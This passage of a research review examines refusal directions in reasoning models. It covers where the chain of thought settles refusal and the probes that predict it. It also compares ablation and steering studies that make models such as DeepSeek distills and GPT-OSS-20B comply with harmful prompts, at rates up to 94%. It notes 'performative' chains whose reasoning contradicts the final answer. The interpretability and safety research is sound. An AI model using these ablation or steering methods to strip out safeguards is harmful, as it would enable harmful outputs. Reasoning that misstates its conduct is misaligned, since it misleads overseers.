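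Individual prompts give stronger evidence, and for some of them the chain clearly decides the outcome. In both DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, at least 32 prompts had an overall standard deviation of 0.43 or more and an average standard deviation within chains of 0.03 or less. With all-or-nothing scores, this can happen only if each chain's answers all agree and the chains split two against three. If the chain made no difference, the probability of such a split would be less than one in a million per prompt.

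### Where in the chain the outcome settles

The researchers then took 32 of these prompts for each of the two models and looked for the point at which the outcome became fixed. They cut each chain before the first sentence and after every sentence, and had the model continue ten times from each cut, writing a new remainder of the chain and a new answer each time. The outcome is still open at a cut if the ten continuations differ in outcome, and probably settled if they all agree.

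In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the spread of outcomes fell sharply near the start of the chain and stayed low, often from the first sentence onward. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually along the chain. A reading at the end of the first sentence could therefore capture most of what the chain contributes in the DeepSeek model but only a small part in GPT-OSS-20B.

The two models differ in size and training, so it isn't clear why their results differ. Distillation trained the smaller model to imitate another model's chains of thought, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety policies. The researchers also selected prompts separately for each model. They print three for each, and the distilled model's are more plainly harmful, while GPT-OSS-20B's are mostly borderline. The results don't cover prompts that a model always refuses or always answers, because the researchers excluded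 them.

In the distill, the opening sentence alone can determine whether the model refuses or complies, as the five openings beginning "Okay, so" showed. Of the 28 openings the paper prints for six prompts, the 12 that mention a user, a question or a request all had mean compliance scores of 0.11 or lower. The other 16, most of which treat the task as the model's own, scored between 0.18 and 0.99. The same sentences had similar effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where the first group scored at most 0.33 and the second at least 0.51. These are chosen examples, so the pattern may be less consistent in general.

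This matters for extraction because a difference in means computed from activations in the opening sentence would partly separate text about a user from first-person text. The resulting direction might still affect refusal, since the wording evidently does. But it could represent how the model frames the task, which affects refusal only indirectly.

### How this fits with early prediction

The chain can decide some outcomes even though Ri and colleagues could predict most refusals from the first thinking token. An activation at the end of the prompt can rank prompts by how often they end in refusal, but it can't distinguish two chains from the same prompt. (The first thinking token is only slightly different, because most chains start with the same few words.)

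A probe with this limitation can still have a high AUROC. Suppose that a share $u$ of prompts are coin flips, which the model refuses half the time, and that it always refuses half of the others and always answers the rest. The best possible probe ranks the always-refused prompts first, the coin flips next and the always-answered prompts last. With one response per prompt, it can go wrong only when it compares a refused coin flip with an answered one. These make up $u^2$ of all pairs of a refused and an answered response, and the probe can only guess at them, so

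$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{u^2}{2}$$

If a probe is otherwise perfect, its AUROC is 0.995 when 10% of prompts are coin flips and 0.82 when 60% are. The AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.95 that Ri and colleagues report would then correspond to 57% and 32% coin flips, respectively. The true share is probably much lower, since real probes also make mistakes on settled prompts. But a high AUROC before thinking doesn't rule out a large role for the chain of thought.

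Early prediction also works outside safety. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso) probed the last token before the chain and concluded that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer by then. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues) predicted fairly well whether a chain of thought would succeed before the model had generated any of it, and later steps didn't always improve the prediction. Neither paper studied refusal, but both results are consistent with the prompt settling many outcomes but not all.

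An experimenter could test whether a position inside the chain adds information by comparing only chains from the same prompt. A probe at the end of the prompt has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on this comparison, so if a probe inside the chain does reliably better, the extra information must come from the chain.

### Predicting outcomes from unfinished chains

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, measured how a probe's predictions of answer safety change as the chain of thought grows. They studied two DeepSeek distills and three existing s1.1 models, which were fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-R1, using only prompts from benchmarks of harmful requests. They cut each chain after every sentence, had the model answer from that point, and labeled the answer safe or unsafe with the benchmark's own evaluator. The probe used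 the last-layer activation at the sentence's final token, reduced to 50 principal components.

They report F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted safe answers that are safe with the share of safe answers that the probe finds. If 25 of 100 answers are safe, and a probe predicts 30 safe answers and is right about 20 of them, the two shares are 67% and 80%. Their harmonic mean gives an F1 of 73 on a scale of 0 to 100.

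For s1.1-7B, with chains of up to 500 tokens, the probe's F1 was 69 to 74 on the three benchmarks, compared with 24 to 33 for random guessing at the base rate. On the StrongREJECT prompts, F1 ranged from 55 for s1.1-14B to 75 for s1.1-32B, with the two distilled models at 56 and 58. F1 also depends on how common safe answers are, so these differences don't show that activations are less informative in some models. Random guessing would score 14 for s1.1-14B and 45 for s1.1-32B.

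Chan and colleagues report that the probe also outperformed classifiers that read the text of the chain, beating the best alternative by an average of 13 points. They attribute much of this gap to "performative" chains, in which the reasoning consistently contradicts the final answer, as when a model explains at length why a request is harmful and then fulfils it.

The prediction improved as the chain progressed. In s1.1-7B, F1 rose roughly in a straight line from 50 before the chain to between 75 and 80 at its end, so the prompt alone supported some prediction and the chain added much more. In the distills, the score levelled off. This may be because their outcomes settle early, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found for some prompts in the Llama distill, but the two studies used different prompts and measures.

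The probes' performance also depended on the distance between the reading and the answer. Probes given 30 to 40 sentences predicted the outcome 50 sentences later with an F1 of about 50 to 60, while those given five or fewer had an F1 of 35 to 40 on distant outcomes. Each probe was trained for one particular combination of sentences given and sentences remaining.

A probe trained only to predict what the model would answer if it stopped immediately predicted the later outcome even better. Chan and colleagues suggest that early sentences largely determine the outcome and later ones elaborate on it. Another possible reason is that the general probe can learn from every cut, whereas a probe for one combination gets at most one training example per chain.

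The label for an unfinished chain can be either the answer that the model would give if it stopped at the cut or the answer that it gives after the full chain. If the model switches between refusing and answering after the cut, the two labels put the same activation in different groups. Anyone who builds a contrast set inside the chain therefore has to choose which label to use. Chan and colleagues made no interventions, so their probes don't show whether intervening with a direction read at the end of a sentence would change refusal.

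### A fixed offset or a chosen sentence

The simplest way to read inside a chain is to take the activation at a fixed position, such as the 50th token, but this can compare different stages of reasoning. The 50th token is halfway through a 100-token chain and 1% of the way through a 5,000-token one, so the model may be weighing whether to refuse in the first and still restating the request in the second. The tokens at that position also differ between chains, so their embeddings don't cancel in the difference in means.

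The words at very early offsets are more similar across chains, but safety information may be harder to read there. *First Token Matters* interprets the models' preference for openings such as "Okay" as the deep layers overriding safety information until the chain is under way. If so, it would be better to read the first few tokens at a middle layer.

Reading at the end of a sentence, as Chan and colleagues did, makes the chains easier to compare. Most sentences end in a full stop, so the token embeddings should mostly cancel, and the activation can draw on the complete sentence. Some tokenizers merge a full stop with the line break that follows, so it's worth checking which token is being read. The experimenter still has to choose a sentence. The first is easy to find and seems to matter most in the Llama distill, at least on prompts where the chain decides the outcome.

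Resampling can identify the sentence at which each chain's outcome settles, but it takes a lot of computation. In the study by Chan and colleagues, the distill's 500-token chains averaged about 31 sentences, so sampling ten continuations after each sentence would require roughly 300 generations per chain. Picking the sentence in which the model first states that it will refuse needs less computation. But chains that end in compliance have no equivalent sentence, so the difference in means would mostly reflect the presence of the statement.

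### Averaging over the whole chain

Yamaguchi and colleagues avoided choosing a token by averaging over all of them. For each chain $r$ and layer $l$, they computed

$$\bar{x}_r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t \in P} x_r^{(l)}(t)$$

where $P$ is the set of all tokens in the chain. They then subtracted the mean of these vectors over answered chains from the mean over refused chains. This chain-of-thought direction generally had a low cosine similarity with their prompt-end direction. They take this as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal in reasoning models.

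The two directions came from different contrast sets, though. For the prompt-end direction, the researchers counted a prompt as refused if at least 80% of its answers scored below 0.2 and as answered if at least 80% scored above 0.8, and they discarded the rest. For the chain-of-thought direction, they sorted individual chains and kept a chain only if all five of its answers fell on the same side. A prompt with two chains that lead to refusal and three that lead to compliance would be excluded from the first set but could supply chains to both groups in the second. The low similarity could therefore be due partly to the difference in prompts and partly to the difference in position.

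The mean over a chain also picks up several things besides the model's tendency to refuse, most obviously refusal wording that the model has already written. In one refused GPT-OSS-20B chain printed in the paper, three of the four sentences state that the request is disallowed or that the model must refuse. A difference in means over such chains would largely represent text about refusing. This matters less in models whose reasoning often contradicts their answers. In Chan and colleagues' study, people who tried to predict outcomes found that words such as "illegal" had no consistent relation to whether the answer was safe. One way to check the influence of refusal wording is to average only over the tokens before the first explicit statement of refusal and see how much the direction changes.

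Length can affect the mean even if the two kinds of chain contain similar text. Suppose the first 20 tokens of every chain have a component of 10 along some axis unrelated to refusal, and all later tokens have 0. The mean is then 2 in a 100-token chain and 0.2 in a 1,000-token chain. If refused chains have 100 tokens and answered ones have 1,000, the difference in means has a component of 1.8 along this axis. How often refused chains are shorter will depend on the model. Some of the same annotators tried using length as a clue and found no consistent relation either.

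Averaging activations within each chain and then across chains, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did, gives every chain the same weight, while pooling all the tokens in a group gives long chains more weight. If a 50-token chain has a mean of 2 along some axis and a 950-token chain has a mean of 6, averaging the chains gives 4, but pooling the tokens gives 5.8.

Differences in topic are likely to be larger inside the chain than at the end of the prompt, because chains usually restate the request and then discuss it. One remedy is to use only prompts that produced both refused and answered chains, take the difference between the two means for each prompt, and average these differences. This cancels out anything that depends only on the prompt. However, only some prompts qualify, mostly those near the border between refusal and compliance. The content of the two kinds of chain would still differ,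 since an answered chain may plan the answer in detail.

Unfinished chains also need a rule, because a chain that reaches the token limit has no answer to place it in either group. Yamaguchi and colleagues excluded such chains when they sampled answers. This is reasonable, but it removes the longest chains, and if those tend to have one outcome, that group loses more of its chains. When the researchers evaluated interventions, they instead scored unfinished responses as 0 to avoid overstating compliance. Applying that rule to a contrast set would be a mistake, because it would label every unfinished chain as refused.

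Reusing chains written by another model saves computation, but the same chain may lead to a different outcome in the model whose activations are being read. One of the opening sentences above had a mean compliance score of 0.60 in the Llama distill, which wrote it, and 1.00 in the Qwen distill. The model being read should therefore at least write its own answers from the borrowed chains, so that the labels come from those answers. Its activations may also partly reflect that the text is unlike its own, though this risk seems smaller for two models distilled from the same teacher than for unrelated ones.

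### The closing thinking token and the refusal cliff

The closing thinking token avoids some of these problems. It is the same token in every finished chain, so its embedding cancels out, and its activation can carry information from the whole chain through attention. The answer follows almost immediately, so the end of the chain is the closest equivalent to the position Arditi and colleagues used in chat models.

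Yin and colleagues found that estimated refusal drops at the end of the chain of thought, which they call the refusal cliff. The drop was larger in deeper layers. In two of the better-aligned models, Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, the estimate sometimes rose at the end instead.

Yin and colleagues got the estimate from a probe trained only on the last-layer activation at the final token, after the closing thinking token. The refused examples were harmful prompts from AdvBench, and the others were harmless prompts from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. The probe was more than 95% accurate on new examples of this kind. They then applied it at every token of the prompt and chain of thought.

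The low values at the end of the chain of thought are more trustworthy than the high ones before it, because the probe was trained on activations at the end. In the middle of the chain, it is applied to activations from ordinary words, which were not in its training data. The two groups it was trained to separate also differed in both harmfulness and refusal, so the high values might mean that the model still represents the request as harmful, not that it is about to refuse.

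Other results suggest that the drop is more than a probe error and depends on what the model has written, not just on the closing token. Although the closing tokens are nearly the same in all chains, the drop occurred on harmful prompts but not on benign ones. When the researchers cut the chain short and inserted the closing thinking token themselves, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often.

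They also identified a few attention heads whose output at the end of the chain pushed the estimate away from refusal. Disabling 3% of the model's heads, chosen this way, reduced harmful answers to below 10%. For comparison, two unmodified DeepSeek distills gave harmful answers to 31 to 32% of the prompts in JailbreakBench. This shows that the heads influence refusal, but not that they do so at the closing thinking token, because the intervention, as the paper defines it, scales a head's output at every token.

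Whether the cliff makes the end of the chain a poor place to extract a refusal direction depends on the contrast set. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this, on the assumption that the estimate drops only in responses that end in compliance.

| Group or difference | Middle of the chain | Closing thinking token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, refused | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Harmful prompts, answered | 0.8 | 0.2 |
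| Harmless prompts, answered | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refused minus answered, harmful prompts only | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Harmful minus harmless, if the model answers 80% of harmful prompts | 0.72 | 0.24 |

With a contrast set of harmful and harmless prompts, the difference at the closing thinking token shrinks to a third of its size in the middle of the chain of thought, and an experimenter might conclude that refusal has disappeared there. With refused and answered responses to harmful prompts, the difference at that token is seven times as large as in the middle, so the same cliff would make it the better position. Yin and colleagues compare curves for different models, but testing the assumption would take separate curves for refused and answered responses.

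A large difference at the closing thinking token wouldn't show where the outcome was settled, because by then the model has often stated in the chain whether it will refuse, and the activation can reflect that text. The token also appears only in finished chains. It can be inserted into unfinished ones, but the activation may then differ from one where the model ended the chain itself, and Yin and colleagues found that cutting a chain short can change the answer.

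## What happens when directions from different positions are used to intervene

Two studies have tested interventions with directions from more than one position, and both used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Their results for that model's prompt-end direction look incompatible. The model still refused most of the main test prompts after Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated the direction, but it complied with up to 94% of prompts when Yang and colleagues steered against the one they extracted.

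### Ablation in four reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated each model's prompt-end and chain-of-thought directions separately while the model wrote a new chain and answer. The main test used 24 prompts that all four models always refused without intervention. Each model wrote five chains per prompt and five answers per chain, for up to 600 answers per model for each direction.

StrongREJECT scores run from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. A judge model rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

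$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2}$$

where refusal is 1 if the judge finds an explicit refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer that does not refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 1)/2, or 0.875. For the 24 prompts, "always refused" meant a score below 0.4, so prompts that got evasive answers could also qualify.

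The judge was an unmodified copy of GPT-OSS-20B, which is also one of the four models tested. On a sample of 200 answers, its scores differed slightly from those of the evaluator's default judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers considered this acceptable.

Unfinished responses received a score of 0. The last column of the table removes this effect by dividing each mean by the share of responses that finished.

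| Model | Ablated direction | Mean score | Standard deviation | Unfinished | Mean of finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | chain-of-thought | 0.888 | 0.281 | 2.6% | 0.91 |
| | prompt-end | 0.294 | 0.421 | 1.2% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | chain-of-thought | 0.713 | 0.404 | 2.4% | 0.73 |
| | prompt-end | 0.819 | 0.320 | 1.4% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | chain-of-thought | 0.498 | 0.476 | 2.7% | 0.51 |
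| | prompt-end | 0.604 | 0.444 | 0.2% | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | chain-of-thought | 0.519 | 0.457 | 4.1% | 0.54 |
| | prompt-end | 0.562 | 0.489 | 39.9% | 0.94 |

In the Llama distill, the chain-of-thought direction was far more effective. In the other three models, the prompt-end direction had the higher mean, but only by 0.04 to 0.11.

Gaps that small could be due to the choice of prompts. Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so 600 answers to 24 prompts provide less information than 600 answers to different prompts. In the worst case, all 25 answers to a prompt would get the same score, and the sample would be no better than 24 single answers. The standard error of the difference in Distill-Qwen-7B would then be

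$$\sqrt{\frac{0.404^2 + 0.320^2}{24}} \approx 0.11$$

which is about as large as the difference itself. In Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, it would be larger than the difference. In the Llama distill, it would be 0.10, and the difference is 0.59. So even on this pessimistic assumption, the Llama result is not a matter of chance. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, partly because both directions were tested on the same prompts, but the table alone doesn't show by how much.

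### Responses that never finish

The prompt-end result for GPT-OSS-20B depends heavily on how unfinished responses count. Only 2.4% of its responses were unfinished without an intervention, compared with 39.9% after ablation of the prompt-end direction. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that the model sometimes got stuck in a loop or wrote gibberish. The responses that did finish had an average score of

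$$\frac{0.562}{1 - 0.399} \approx 0.94$$

The mean was 0.562 mainly because the model never reached an answer in two out of five cases. When it did reach one, it nearly always complied.

Counting unfinished responses as 0 makes sense for measuring how often an ablated model gives harmful answers. It is less suitable for measuring whether a direction controls refusal, because a model stuck in a loop has neither refused nor complied. However, 0.94 could be too high for that second purpose, since the model may have got stuck mainly on prompts it would otherwise have refused.

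If none of the unfinished responses under the prompt-end direction would have complied, that direction's mean stays at 0.562. If all the unfinished responses under the chain-of-thought direction would have complied fully, its mean rises from 0.519 to 0.560. So whatever the missing answers would have been, ablating the prompt-end direction made GPT-OSS-20B comply at least as much on these 24 prompts as ablating the chain-of-thought direction did.

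An ablation that prevents 40% of responses from finishing evidently disrupts more than refusal. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* reports a similar problem in the larger GPT-OSS-120B, where steering with the refusal vector made the model reason endlessly. These models check requests against a policy as they reason, and perhaps finishing that check depends on the refusal direction, though neither study tests this.

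### The full test set

Yamaguchi and colleagues also ablated both directions on all 487 prompts held out from extraction. Here they report the share of prompts whose mean score across all responses was below 0.4, again counting unfinished responses as 0.

| Intervention | Distill-Llama-8B | Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 29.8% | 60.0% | 93.4% |
| Prompt-end direction ablated | 10.1% | 4.1% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
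| Chain-of-thought direction ablated | 0.4% | 3.9% | 7.5% | 3.5% |

The chain-of-thought direction now does better in all four models, including the three where it had the lower mean on the 24 prompts. But the difference is about one prompt out of 487 in Distill-Qwen-7B and about five in Qwen3-8B.

In GPT-OSS-20B it amounts to about 17 prompts, which unfinished responses could explain. If finished responses average 0.94, a prompt's mean falls below 0.4 once more than 57% of its responses are unfinished. A prompt with 40% unfinished responses still has a mean of 0.56 and counts as answered. The scoring rule therefore affects this measure less than it affects the mean score, even though the model may be looping just as often.

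The change in ranking suggests that neither position is reliably better in these three models. Both directions also remove most refusals in all of them, so the end of the prompt probably carries some usable information about refusal in reasoning models.

Even in the Llama distill, the prompt-end direction cut refusals from 38.7% to 10.1%, a net reduction of about three quarters. Its mean score of 0.294 comes from a much harder test of 24 prompts, less than 5% of the held-out set. All four models refused every one of these prompts, including Distill-Qwen-7B, which refused fewer than a third of the prompts overall. The full set includes prompts that the Llama distill refuses only most of the time, and a smaller effect is enough to move those past the threshold.

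### What changed along with the position

The two procedures behind these results differ in their contrast sets as well as in where they read activations. The researchers sorted whole prompts for one direction and individual chains for the other.

The layers also differed between directions. The researchers tried each direction at a range of layers on a small part of the held-out set and kept the layer that gave high scores without too many incoherent or unfinished responses.

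| Layer chosen for | Distill-Llama-8B | Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-end direction | 15 | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| Chain-of-thought direction | 23 | 21 | 23 | 19 |

The chain-of-thought direction came from a later layer in every model. Using each direction's best layer is reasonable for finding the more effective one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of token position. The trial prompts also came from the same held-out set as the 24 test prompts, so any overlap would make both directions' scores somewhat too high.

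An earlier version of the study, *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations* (2025), covered only the Llama distill but kept more of these factors constant. It used the same refused and answered responses and the same layer, 17, for both positions. On 116 test prompts, ablating the chain-of-thought direction, which this version averaged over the first 150 tokens of the chain, raised the mean score from 0.01 to 0.71, while ablating the prompt-end direction raised it only to 0.06. The unmodified model averaged more than that, 0.14, when the researchers sampled five new responses per prompt, so there is no sign that ablating the prompt-end direction had any effect.

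However, that design favoured the chain of thought. The researchers chose layer 17 because activations inside the chain separated best there. They also labelled each prompt by a single sampled response, so a prompt that the model refuses half the time could land in either group by chance. Activations inside the chain would still match the label, because they come from the same response. Activations at the end of the prompt would be the same whichever label the prompt received, so mislabelled prompts would shrink the difference between the group means at that position. The later version largely removes this problem by keeping only prompts where at least 80% of the answers agreed. This may partly explain why the prompt-end direction did better in that version, although the test prompts also changed.

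The side effects of the two directions are also hard to compare. The losses of 5 to 30% on benign benchmarks, which cover competition mathematics, graduate-level science and general reasoning, come only from ablating the chain-of-thought direction, whereas the much smaller losses in the 2024 chat models came from ablating prompt-end directions. The larger losses could mean that refusal is more entangled with general ability in reasoning models, or they could result from the reading position. A mean over whole chains could easily include features of reasoning in general, which ablation would also remove. Running the same benchmarks with the prompt-end direction ablated would help settle this, at least outside GPT-OSS-20B, where the unfinished responses already suggest large side effects.

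A similar problem arises when experimenters compare a model with thinking on and off. *From Latents to Wires* (2026) uses directional ablation as a baseline for a different model-editing method. With thinking off, the candidate directions come from every template position after the user's message, nine in the Qwen model and two in the GLM model. With thinking on, they all come from the closing thinking token and differ only in layer. If the baseline worked better in one mode, the cause could be the mode, the reading position or the number of candidates.

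Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that several directions contribute to refusal. The intervention results fit this suggestion, since both directions removed most refusals in three models. But the low cosine similarity they base it on could also come from the kinds of refusal in each contrast set. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2026) examined eleven categories of refusal and other non-compliance, such as safety refusals and requests that lack necessary information, and found that they correspond to distinct directions. Two contrast sets with different mixes of refusals could therefore give different directions even at the same token.

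### Steering with the chain kept, removed or rewritten

Yang and colleagues studied only the Llama distill, but they varied what happened to the chain of thought during the intervention. They extracted one direction at the last template token before the chain and another at the last token of the end-of-thinking marker. Each direction was the mean activation for 100 harmful instructions that the model refused minus the mean for 100 harmless Alpaca instructions.

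To steer the model toward compliance, they subtracted a multiple of the resulting vector at one layer and all token positions. They tested this on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench. Without steering, the model refused all of them under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

| Where the direction was read | Steering during the answer | Chain of thought | Compliance |
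|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | original | 0% |
| end of prompt | yes | original | 39% |
| end of thinking | yes | original | 43% |
| end of prompt | yes | none | 70% |
| end of prompt | yes | rewritten under steering | 94% |
| end of prompt | no | rewritten under steering | 48% |

In the rows with the original chain, the model had written its chain without steering, and only the answer was new. In the last row, the model answered without steering, using a chain it had written under steering. The paper's abstract reports this as retaining 48% of the effect, but 48% is the compliance rate itself, which is 51% of the 94%.

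Each steered result comes from whichever of the layers the researchers tried scored highest on the test prompts themselves. With 100 prompts, this could inflate each figure by a few points. That hardly affects the contrast between 39% and 94%, but it makes the difference between 39% and 43% meaningless, so the study gives no reason to prefer either reading position.

It also compares the two positions only with the original chain of thought in place. Yang and colleagues did not use the end-of-thinking direction in the other conditions because its token appears only after a chain has been written. But a direction can be applied at tokens other than the one it came from. Yamaguchi and colleagues, for example, ablated the chain-of-thought direction at every token. How well the end-of-thinking direction would work while the model writes a new chain is still unknown.

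The results for the prompt-end direction can be arranged by whether the chain was steered and whether the answer was.

| | Answer not steered | Answer steered |
|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 0% | 39% |
| Chain written under steering | 48% | 94% |

Steering both the chain and the answer produces compliance on 94% of prompts, compared with 39% for steering the answer alone and 48% for steering the chain alone. If the two interventions worked independently on each prompt, both would fail on 0.61 × 0.52, or about 32%, leaving 68% compliance. The actual rate is much higher, so the combination must work on many prompts where neither intervention works alone. This comparison is rough because the 39% and the 94% may come from different layers.

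Yang and colleagues conclude that the original chain works against steering, since compliance was 70% without a chain and only 39% with the original one. The original chains all came from responses that ended in refusal, so it isn't surprising that they favour refusing. More importantly, the table has no row for removing the chain without steering. Ri and colleagues found that switching thinking off changed a model's usual outcome on up to 30% of prompts. If removing the chain alone made the Llama distill comply with some of these 100 instructions, part of the 70% would not be due to the refusal direction.

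The original chains also varied in how strongly they opposed the request. In both fixed-chain successes that the paper prints, most of the chain works through the request, and the objections are brief. The paper also prints the original chain from a case where the rewritten chain led to compliance, and that original is almost entirely objections. These are only a few selected examples, but they suggest that steering the answer alone may work mainly when the chain already contains most of the planning.

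The unsteered model complied in only 48% of cases when given a steered chain. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the outcome usually varies much less than this once the chain is fixed, but they used chains that the unmodified model had written itself. A steered chain is partly foreign to the unsteered model, which also still processes the harmful prompt normally and may refuse because of it.

The 2025 version of their study, *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, reports a related test. The mean score was 0.78 when the researchers ablated a chain-of-thought direction at all tokens, and 0.69 when they ablated it only at tokens in the chain. In the second condition, they did not intervene on the answer tokens, but those tokens could still attend to the altered activations in the chain. In the test by Yang and colleagues, only the chain's words carried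 over. This difference may help explain why 0.69 is so much closer to 0.78 than 48% is to 94%, although the two studies used different directions and measures.

### Why the same model gives two answers

The two studies of the Llama distill each report a result that involves a direction read at the end of the prompt and a newly written chain of thought.

| | Yamaguchi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
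|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | mean over the end-of-prompt template tokens | last template token |
| Contrast set | refused and answered prompts, all harmful or borderline | refused harmful and harmless prompts |
| Intervention | ablation at every layer | subtraction at one layer |
| Layer choice | best in a small trial | best on the test prompts |
| Test prompts | 24 that four models always refuse | 100 that this model refused once |
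| Decoding | sampled, up to 25 answers per prompt | greedy |
| Measure | mean score from 0 to 1 | share of answers that comply |
| Result | 0.294 | 94% |

Yamaguchi and colleagues let the model write a new chain during the intervention, so the matching condition in Yang and colleagues' study is the one that gave 94%. Their figure of 0.294 is close to the 39% that Yang and colleagues found with the original chain only by coincidence.

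The difference in measures can't explain much of the gap. Nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, so the mean of 0.294 doesn't come from answers that all comply weakly, which a yes-or-no measure might count as compliance. The standard deviation of 0.421 shows this. For a score $s$, the mean of $s^2$ is $0.421^2 + 0.294^2$, or about 0.264, so the mean of $s(1-s)$ is only 0.030.

This gives an upper limit on the share of answers that complied even weakly. For any score of 0.25 or more, $s + 4s(1-s)$ is at least 1, and for lower scores it is never negative, so

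$$P(s \ge 0.25) \le 0.294 + 4 \times 0.030 \approx 0.42$$

At most 42% of the answers scored 0.25 or higher, so a more lenient judge would also have to count most of the answers near 0 as compliance to reach 94%.

The 94% still warrants caution. One printed example that Yang and colleagues count as compliance summarises ideas from the chain, calls the request illegal and unethical, and finally recommends a lawful alternative. StrongREJECT might give such an answer a low score. They also describe their measure inconsistently, as a refusal score in the main text and a guard model in the appendix. If the guard model misread 16% of refusals, as it did in the hand-labelled sample, the baseline should have shown about 16% compliance instead of 0%. The sample may have been too small to give a reliable error rate.

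The choice of test prompts matters. With the same model, direction and intervention, ablation left most of the 24 hardest prompts refused but removed about three quarters of refusals in the full test set. The 100 JailbreakBench instructions only had to be refused once, by one model, to be included, so they are probably easier on the whole than the 24. This could account for much of the gap between the two studies, though the change from a mean score to a threshold makes it hard to say how much.

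A badly chosen layer is a less likely explanation, because both studies tried a range of layers and reported a good one. Yamaguchi and colleagues used few prompts to choose a layer, so they may have missed the best one. But a direction that could reverse nearly all refusals at some layer should have stood out even in a small trial.

The published results provide much less evidence on whether to use ablation or subtraction. In the toy model from the start, the refusal direction has length 5, and the harmful mean (4, 5) lies 6.4 units along it. Ablation brings this to 0. Subtracting the vector once brings it to 1.4, the same as the harmless mean, and subtracting it twice brings it to −3.6, well below any value in either group. Subtracting a large multiple can therefore change the activation much more than ablation does, and Yang and colleagues don't state the multiple they used. However, they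 subtracted the vector at only one layer, so later layers could restore part of what it removed, while ablation at every layer prevents this. Neither study applied both interventions to the same prompt-end direction.

The contrast set may well matter too. Yang and colleagues' direction should include harmfulness as well as refusal, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues' contrast set should cancel much of the harmfulness. If the model's chain of thought depends on whether the model treats the request as harmful, a direction that includes harmfulness would influence the chain more.

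The printed outputs fit this explanation. In three of the four examples that Yamaguchi and colleagues give, the ablated model still describes the request as illegal or harmful before complying. Yang and colleagues noticed that the model's chains of thought stressed ethical objections without steering but omitted them with steering, though they did not check whether this held in all cases.

The 2025 version also reports that adding 25 harmful and 25 harmless examples to the contrast set raised the score after ablation from 0.71 to 0.78. But this was for the chain-of-thought direction, and the improvement could be due to the larger sample or to chance.

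The 2025 version averaged over the last three template tokens, which could also have weakened the prompt-end direction. In an extreme case, the differences in means at the three tokens would be equally long and perpendicular to one another, and only the last token's difference would affect refusal. That difference would have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, with the average, and ablating the average would leave 82% of the last token's difference by length. Neighbouring template tokens are probably much more alike than this, in which case averaging would do little harm.

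No experiment on this model has yet varied the intervention, the contrast set or the averaging on its own. Testing every combination of the two studies' choices on these three points would take eight runs on the same prompts, with a new chain of thought generated in each run.

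## Telling false replications and false failures from real ones

Arditi and colleagues made several claims in 2024, and each needs its own test in reasoning models.

| Part | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Adding one direction makes the model refuse harmless requests | Activation addition on harmless prompts |
| Suppression | Removing the direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests | Ablation on harmful prompts that the model normally refuses |
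| Preservation | Removing it leaves the model's other abilities mostly intact | Unrelated benchmarks before and after ablation |
| Location | The direction can be read at the end of the prompt | Extraction at the post-instruction tokens |

The fourth claim is weaker than it may sound. The 2024 study took all its candidate vectors from post-instruction tokens, so it showed that these tokens are a good enough place to read a refusal direction in chat models, but not that other places are worse.

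The main studies of reasoning models each cover only some of the parts. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested suppression and preservation but not induction, and Yang and colleagues tested only suppression. *First Token Matters* comes closer to testing both suppression and induction. It pushed two DeepSeek distills toward and away from refusal, using refusal vectors taken from related chat models. On JailbreakBench, pushing the Llama-8B distill away from refusal raised its rate of unsafe answers from 45% to 75%, and pushing it toward refusal lowered the rate to 21%. For the Qwen-7B distill, the rate rose from 59% to 87% or fell to 27%. But these were harmful prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that the vectors can make a reasoning model refuse a harmless request.

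### When three parts hold and the fourth fails

Suppose a reasoning model's activations at the end of the prompt represent whether the request is harmful but contain no refusal signal, which appears only after the first sentence of the chain of thought. The difference in means between refused and answered harmful prompts is then almost zero at the end of the prompt and large at the end of that sentence. Adding the vector from the later position makes the model refuse harmless requests (induction), ablating it stops refusals of harmful ones (suppression), and benchmark scores barely change (preservation). Only the location fails to replicate.

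On a strict view, this model fails to replicate the 2024 result. Arditi and colleagues read activations at the end of the prompt on the grounds that the model formulates its response there. If no refusal direction can be read there, that explanation doesn't carry over to the new model, and neither does the ability to measure refusal before the model writes anything. A direction read inside the chain of thought might also represent something different, because it comes partly from text the model has already written.

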